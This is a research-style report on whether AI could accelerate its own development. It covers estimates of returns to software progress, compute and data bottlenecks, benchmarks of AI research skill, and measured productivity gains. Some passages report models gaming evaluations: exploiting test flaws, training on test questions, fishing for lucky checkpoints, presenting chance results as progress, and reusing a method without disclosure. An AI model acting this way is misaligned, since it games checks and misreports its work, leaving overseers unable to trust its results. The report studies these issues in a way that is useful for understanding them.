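In a takeoff on existing chips, the true r could be lower than these estimates. AI companies were rapidly adding computing power during the period the data cover, so some gains that look like better software may have depended on larger training runs. But r could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of weaker ones, although there may be no number of mediocre researchers who can replace an outstanding one.

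### Compute for experiments

Even millions of AI researchers would need computing power, or compute, to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When compute is fixed, adding researchers can keep raising research output if σ is above 1, but output approaches a ceiling if σ is below 1. In that case, research could accelerate indefinitely only if ideas got easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have set off the acceleration alone, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible.

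One study examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted strongly towards compute, which gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. This suggests that staff and compute can easily replace each other.

The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as a company's biggest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. The estimate of σ was then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

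Both results rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first estimate depends heavily on how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

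The choice between the two versions depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models. They can already predict some results from very small models, but other improvements matter mainly at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. More efficient software lets researchers run experiments with less computing power, but it also makes the models they are trying to improve effectively larger, so it doesn't remove the problem by itself.

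A ceiling might still be high enough for a hard takeoff. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with σ at about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. At that pace, a year's progress would take 12 days. But the ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If labour and compute have equal weight, the same formula gives a ceiling of 32 times the current pace when σ is 0.83 and only twice when σ is 0.5.

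When σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but the shortage of compute still weakens the loop. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labour accounts for only about a third of what companies spend on research, so they would divide r by three. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and progress slows after full automation. The same history of AI research is therefore consistent with either an explosion or a slowdown, depending on the value of σ, which nobody has measured well.

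Companies may also need more compute to benefit from better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that recent advances have helped large training runs much more than small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, AI might discover algorithms that are useful only in training runs too large for any company to carry out. However, researchers may have found algorithms that favor large runs because companies were planning ever larger models. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that help at the existing scale.

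### Data

Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present pace of AI progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. Models can instead learn from their own attempts wherever a program can check the results, as DeepSeek's did with mathematics. AI research partly suits this approach, because an AI can change a training program, run it and measure whether the model improved. In biology, a comparable test may take months in a laboratory.

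AI could become much better at improving AI without improving nearly as much at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms, so it could continue while other abilities lagged. The result might be an intelligence explosion in programming and mathematics, but not a hard takeoff to AI that is far superhuman in general. A narrow acceleration could become a hard takeoff if the AI discovered a way to learn unfamiliar skills from very few examples.

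Nobody knows how much past software progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely if most of that progress came from data. Even then, AI might be able to produce the data, for instance by filtering text or designing new problems for models to practise on.

### Tasks that resist automation

The standard model starts from full automation and treats all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If capability is too low, research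 has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. A company that automates more tasks without enough efficiency spreads the same chips over all of them and gets little done on each.

If AI labour were unlimited, people could concentrate on the tasks AI can't do. Research output would then reach at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people would produce alone. Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ now measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. A σ of zero means research needs every task in fixed proportions.

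| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest speed-up, σ = 0 | Highest speed-up, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

Real companies have limited chips and would stay far below the larger figures. But the table shows why the last few tasks matter so much, and why an explosion could start before AI can do all of them. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of the work, and the outcome depends on how fast their share shrinks.

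Tadepalli calculates separate returns for progress in capability and in efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%.

The real chance of an explosion could be well below 49%, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. The capability estimate may also be too high, because it relies on METR's time horizons. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability at the kinds of task METR tests. An AI could have such a horizon and still lack the creativity some research requires.

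Uneven automation could also produce a false alarm, a burst of progress that might look just like the start of a takeoff for a few months. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which could cause "growth spurts". Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other.

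### The length of training runs

Some steps, such as large training runs, take time no matter how many researchers and chips a company has. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

Real AI systems improve in steps, but the standard model treats improvement as continuous, so A reaches infinity on a particular date if r stays above 1. If every step takes at least a month, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so A stays finite however much each step adds. To reach infinity, the steps must keep getting shorter. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would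 fit into four years. Ord thinks the time between generations of real AI systems is very unlikely to shrink towards zero like this.

He considers a different course plausible, in which progress accelerates while automation shortens each generation, then continues at a steady but very high rate once generations can get no shorter. Progress would eventually level off as AI approached some limit.

This is only weakly reassuring, because a hard takeoff doesn't require infinite progress. If each generation took three months and tripled A, A would grow 81-fold in a year. Ord himself stresses that progress at ten times the human pace would be dangerous, even if it never accelerated further.

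Companies may also be able to complete the loop without a full training run, by giving an existing model further training or better tools. More efficient training would shorten the full runs too. Ord doubts that the quickest loops would achieve much on their own. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model within seconds, but the gains would probably run out soon if the model never changed.

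### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop at its present strength instead of assuming full automation. They asked when AI would be enough to keep progress accelerating with no further growth in staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

1. How fast software improves relative to the growth in research effort. They put this at about 1.
2. How much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
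3. How many points AI gains from a given proportional improvement in software. They put this at about 6.5.

The product must exceed 1, so the second quantity must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests that productivity rises by about 9% for each point that models gain. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive after models had gained 16 points, and 9% growth compounded 16 times gives roughly a factor of four. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because speeding up single tasks doesn't speed up a whole research programme equally.

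The 15% threshold is no more certain. It assumes that the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold figure is right and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the reported gains already exceed it. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any of the brakes overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

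### The sceptic's case

A takeoff requires every brake to fail, because one strong brake is enough to stop it. If each of the five had an 80% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all five would fail would be only about 33%. This is a good reason not to infer a takeoff from a favourable estimate of r alone. But the brakes aren't independent. For example, an AI that could predict the behaviour of large models from tiny experiments would need both less compute and less time. Some brakes might also take hold only after a year or two of extremely fast progress.

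The AI researcher Nathan Lambert raises a different objection in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He expects AI to become reliable at many tasks that it could previously do only occasionally, but not intelligent enough to transform whole fields. AI would find bugs far better than programmers do, but most of the constraints on building software would remain.

AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics by August 2026, which is evidence against the broader form of this claim. Lambert's point about constraints is stronger. A proof needs no factory or three-month experiment, and a computer can check it. An equally talented AI researcher would still have to wait for training runs and compete for chips.

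Even researchers who take the possibility more seriously aren't certain of a dramatic outcome. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one.

### What to measure

Each brake suggests something to measure inside AI companies:

| Brake | Measurement | Result that would make a takeoff more likely |
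|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Growth of software efficiency compared with growth of research effort | Efficiency grows faster than effort |
| Compute for experiments | Progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both | Extra staff help almost as much without extra compute |
| Data | Gains on tasks that a program can't check | They keep up with gains in code and mathematics |
| Tasks that resist automation | The share of research tasks that still need people | It keeps shrinking quickly |
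| Training time | Generation time | It keeps falling |

Software efficiency is the most urgent of these. Tadepalli calculates that knowing its true rate of growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth produced one. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, partly because outsiders don't know how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research, a figure needed to calculate how fast research effort is growing.

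Experiments could answer more questions about compute than company records. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper substitute, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The managers would be making informed guesses. Ord wants companies to report their generation times, which they must already know.

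No single measurement could confirm that a takeoff had begun. Ord points out that an explosion depends on returns at levels of AI that nobody has reached, so the feedback loop may become stronger or weaker than it is today. Current measures of software progress are also far too rough to detect small differences near the threshold. If λ is 1, a 12-month doubling is followed by one of 12.4 months when r is 0.95, and one of 11.6 months when r is 1.05. Observers would need to follow the trend over several doublings, and if r were well above 1, each doubling would leave them less time to respond than the last.

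## Which abilities would AI need to improve itself, and how close is it?

A few research tasks that AI can't do could hold back a takeoff, even if AI did all the others. By late 2026, AI could outperform experts at some parts of AI research but did little better than guessing at others.

### The parts of AI research

In a project to make a language model better at mathematics, someone might suggest training it on problems it almost solved, and someone then has to write and run the code. The researchers may have fifty possible experiments and enough chips for only ten, so they need research taste to pick the right ones. If an experiment raises the model's score by two points, they have to judge whether the gain is real or luck. The project may last for months, and they must abandon dead ends while staying focused on the original question.

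A full list would be much longer. Epoch AI has drafted one with more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated, on a scale of 0 to 5, how far current AI automates each task.

Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected AI to master engineering sooner than coming up with ideas. A year later, 15 of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) made a similar distinction between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two of them thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad.

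### Signs that researchers named in 2025

Field and colleagues interviewed people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through small improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. But the interviewees named the achievements that would change their minds before anyone knew the results, so nobody could adjust the signs afterwards.

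| Sign named in 2025 | Named by | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes 40-hour tasks half the time | Company researcher | Roughly met |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Professor | Met for length, not for correctness |
| AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided | Nonprofit researcher | Partly met |
| AI invents a new training method and shows that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters | PhD student | No known public case |
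| AI gets better at judging research ideas in a field it wasn't trained on | Technology company researcher | No clear evidence |

The company researcher guessed that 40-hour tasks were five doublings away, at about four months each, which implied a date of spring 2027. AI reached that length about six months sooner.

The professor wanted enough correct code to rewrite most of PyTorch, the software that many AI researchers build on. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had written a C compiler of about 100,000 lines. It could build the Linux operating system but still had faults. Agents can also adapt small existing models without help, but that is easier than training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch.

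All the signs that AI has met involve carrying out work specified by someone else. There is no clear evidence yet for two signs, which involve coming up with ideas and judging them.

### The ladder in AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario orders these abilities from least to most advanced. For each one, it gives a guess at how many times faster AI progress would be than with human researchers alone.

| Rung | What the AI can do | Speed of AI progress |
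|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding that the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher, on the same terms | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every kind of mental work, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 times |

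Research taste accounts for most of the gap between the first two milestones. In the scenario, AI closes that gap in five months because superhuman coders are already speeding up the research. The speeds are the forecasters' estimates, and nobody has measured them.

No published test shows that AI has reached even the first milestone, matching the best engineers at every coding task in AI research. But AI may not reach the milestones in order. It has already beaten experts at a kind of research taste, an ability that comes after coding in the sequence, yet it still makes coding mistakes that a good engineer would catch.

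### Writing code: METR's time horizons

Scores on coding tests have become hard to interpret. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic's Jack Clark, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Flaws in the test should limit scores to roughly 84%, so the model may have memorized some of the answers. Clark also reports that most people he meets at the leading AI companies now code entirely through AI, but this is better evidence that AI is useful than that it could work alone.

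METR uses a different scale, based on how long tasks take people. Its method has four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do the tasks, and METR times them. The original set, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined two existing collections with 66 new, shorter tasks.
2. An AI agent attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
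3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The length at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the length at which it passes through 80%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of 12 hours and b at 0.5, a model would succeed at 73% of three-hour tasks and 27% of 48-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about an hour and three quarters. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, since it may finish the task in a few minutes.

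Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), it showed that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the old rate.

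Equal multiples of task length may not reflect equal gains in ability, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests that the older part of METR's graph exaggerates progress. It doesn't account for the recent speed-up, which happened at lengths where longer tasks are harder.

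### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Once a model passes most of the suite, the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

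Estimates of the longest time horizons are very uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human completion times for the longest tasks were also more often guessed than measured. Estimates of shorter horizons are more reliable. When METR re-estimated 14 models with a new task suite in January 2026, most of the results fell within the earlier ranges.

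Cheating can affect these estimates even more than the shortage of tasks does. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in some tests instead of doing the work. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

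METR's November suite includes much longer tasks, but their human times are again estimates. Measuring such times properly, by having three people each do fifty 40-hour tasks, would cost about $714,000 at $119 an hour, the rate one recent study used to value its experts' time. If horizons keep growing tenfold a year, those tasks would soon be too easy as well.

### Running experiments

After writing a program that runs correctly, a researcher still has to use it to improve a model. RE-Bench, which Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024, was an early test of whether AI could do this. It contained seven tasks, such as making a piece of chip software faster or using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks.

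Given two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried ideas far faster than people but soon stopped making progress. By the end of 2025, the best agents had passed the human baseline.

PostTrainBench (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the ten-hour fine-tuning test, covers a larger part of an AI company's work. Agents start from small models that have learned only to continue text. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions trained by the models' own developers, although the developers had far more time and were aiming at many skills at once. Agents sometimes beat the developers on narrow goals. One raised a Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's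 own version scored 67%. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had fine-tuned.

Those results date from March 2026, and newer models are better at this kind of work. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR relied mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

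All of these tests use far less computing power than the experiments that matter most to AI companies. OpenRSI, a university-backed project, plans tests that need up to 20,864 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. At $2.50 an hour, one run of the largest test would cost about $52,000.

### Choosing experiments

In October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated choosing experiments from running them. The AI under test describes an experiment in words. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one chip and reports back, and the first AI then decides what to try next. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

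Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of them recently at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks through the same coding AI. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model needs 20 chip-hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its "compute multiplier" is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, a 2023 model. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months since. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

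The quality of the models' final results has grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows over time. If an expert's score barely rises between the tenth hour and the fortieth, a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score in ten hours and get a multiplier of 4. The three-month figure therefore measures how fast AI is learning to save computing power rather than how fast its discoveries are improving.

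The tasks also suit AI because each has a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate, whereas researchers often have to invent their own measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts never tried the harder version.

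If the trend applies to research inside AI companies, it strengthens the feedback loop considerably. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that AI's contribution to research was growing too slowly to sustain the loop without more staff or chips, but they left out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that including it would make the loop sustain itself over most of the plausible range, assuming AI already directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions.

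When they also put their figure into a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. That calculation assumes that AI is getting better at picking problems as fast as at picking experiments, an assumption TasteVal doesn't test.

### Having new ideas

TasteVal found almost no evidence that the models had original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published work. Most used a standard recipe or combined known techniques, and a few changed a technique. None contained a new component, and a search through about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs found none either.

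The experts invented nothing on these tasks either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a standard recipe, 72% combined known techniques and 8% modified a known technique. AI can therefore match an expert on a 40-hour task without being original, and the models' lack of inventions doesn't show that they are less original than people.

Epoch AI set a harder test, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch chose a training method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the method, to invent something as good. Each model had 3,000 chip-hours, which is 75 times TasteVal's allowance, but no internet access.

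Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye corrected for that. Even this gain seemed to come from Sol's existing knowledge of older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Knowing the published method wasn't enough either. It was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. So part of the difficulty was getting a complicated method to work.

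This test was unfair to AI in one way, because Owen and Bye picked a method that had succeeded, and most human research projects don't produce anything as good. If one expert project in twenty does, then an expert given the same 3,000 hours would usually fail too. The result is good evidence that AI couldn't yet produce such successes on demand, but measuring how far it was behind a typical researcher would require giving people the same assignment.

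*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ideas without running experiments. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on the specific approaches. This method measures how well models predict what people will do, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly.

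### Judging ideas and results

An AI that can recognise good ideas doesn't need to produce them often, because it can generate thousands of ideas and keep the best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgement. Experienced AI safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident. A human researcher would agree with these choices an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60%.

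Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs only at its maximum reasoning effort, and at low effort it agreed on 48%. Random guesses would match the researchers on between 40% and 60% of the pairs about 95 times in 100, so even Fable 5's best result is at the edge of what luck would usually produce.

The human standard is weak too. Before the discussions, the human researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The models did not take part in any discussion. Nobody carried out the proposals to find out which were better, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could be right.

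An AI with weak judgement would often discard its best ideas. Suppose an AI writes 16 proposals, one of which is clearly the best, and a judge compares them in pairs in a knockout contest until one is left. The best proposal has to win four times. If the judge picks the better proposal in a pair 60% of the time, the best one wins 13% of contests, about twice as often as by chance. At 77% accuracy, it wins 35% of contests, and at 90%, it wins 66%.

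Judging results is a separate skill, and AI was weak at it too. In TasteVal, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical runs, but did so to get a better result by chance. Fable 5 noted that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and the write-ups presented lucky results as progress. If a company can't trust its AI's reports, people have to check each one, which uses up the time automation was supposed to save.

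AI is getting better at predicting the results of experiments before they run. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 TasteVal experiments from their descriptions and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a rule that repeats the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by about October 2030. This progress is much slower than the three-month doubling in TasteVal's main result.

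### Keeping a long project on course

METR's longest tasks take a person about a week, but a research project can last months, and nobody knows at the start exactly what a good result would be. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from real research projects whose answers were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can finish every technical step without producing an acceptable answer.

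Larger tests have had similar results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) gave agents 12 hours for each of 25 research challenges and left them to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

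AI agents have become more persistent, at least over a few days. In 2024, the agents in RE-Bench typically stalled within hours. In TasteVal, 21% of GPT-5's runs were still improving after 30 of their 40 chip-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

### How both kinds of result can be true

The tests differ in how much of the research people had already done, and in what they compare AI with.

| Test | What people supplied | Comparison | Best AI result |
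|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | The problem and a quick, exact score | Best expert attempt at a 40-hour task | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Epoch AI's invention test | The problem and an exact score | A successful published method | 15% of its gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | An open question | The standards of the original researchers | Both results rejected |
| TASTE | Two proposals | Experienced researchers' choices | 60% agreement, against 77% for people |

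AI does best when someone has chosen the problem, an exact score exists, and known techniques are enough. It can then make many small improvements faster and more cheaply than an expert. The agents failed Epoch AI's test even though it supplied a score. They needed a less obvious idea and the skill to make it work. The other two tests had no score to guide them.

The models' ages also explain part of the difference. Owen and Bye needed models that hadn't been trained on the published method, which ruled out the newest ones. Opus 5.5 was among the newest models in TasteVal, and nobody knows how it would do on a comparable invention that wasn't in its training data.

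Strength in one part of research can't always make up for weakness in another. An AI that can run 2.3 times as many projects as a person on the same chips, but picks a worthwhile problem only 43% as often, gets no more useful results than the person would. If people pick the problems, they can get the full 2.3-fold gain. This is a good reason to expect AI to speed up research well before it can do research alone.

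### The most telling missing ability

The ability to watch for is reliably predicting which research directions will succeed before much computing power has been used on them. An AI that could do this would remove the main reason for keeping people involved, and it would need fewer chips, which are scarcer than ideas. It could also make up for a lack of originality by sorting through enormous numbers of its own mediocre proposals.

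A single brilliant invention would be less informative. An AI that tries thousands of ideas will occasionally find a good one by luck, and people might have steered it or picked out the success afterwards. Longer time horizons would also be less informative, because horizons could keep growing while people still chose every problem.

A company could test this judgement without waiting for a famous discovery. It could have its AI and its best researchers rank the same proposed experiments, then run the experiments and compare both rankings with the results. To rule out memory and luck, the test should cover many experiments on topics newer than the AI's training data. It should also include large training runs, since TasteVal's prediction test covers only experiments that fit on one chip. If the AI's rankings beat the researchers' for several months in a row, the company would have little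 reason to keep having people choose the experiments.

A takeoff could still begin without this ability. If a very large number of small improvements were enough, a company with plenty of chips could let AI test mediocre ideas in bulk and keep whatever worked. Observers would then have to look for warning signs in the rate of progress, since AI might still do badly on every test of judgement.

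## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI is doing useful research, the companies that use it should be improving their models faster than before, even if those models still do badly on tests of judgement. By late 2026, several companies had published figures, but these measure different things: output, such as lines of code; uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's useful work; and pace, the rate at which a company's models improve. On plausible assumptions, eight times as much code means an uplift of about 2.8 and only about a 1.4-fold increase in pace. Pace matters most for a takeoff but is the hardest of the three to measure from outside the company.

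### Code, revenue and unsupervised work

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer added per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high as in 2024.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code but not its quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have done this work without Claude, so it didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time.

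People outside the companies sometimes look at revenue instead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, even if neither company grew any faster than before.

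The share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision is a better measure, because it counts finished work. At Anthropic, this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026. If that 26% takes none of the staff's time and everything else takes as long as before, the same people could get through 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, if AI took over the least valuable quarter or if its work takes long to check.

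### Asking people and timing them

The simplest way to measure uplift is to ask people how much faster AI makes them, but they can be wrong even about whether it helps. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

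The tools in that trial were soon out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these results unreliable because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

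The resulting error can be large. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to two hours each but doesn't speed up the rest. AI then reduces the total from 200 hours to 110, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial would show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial found. As AI improves and the answer becomes more important, this kind of trial will get harder to run because fewer people will agree to work without AI.

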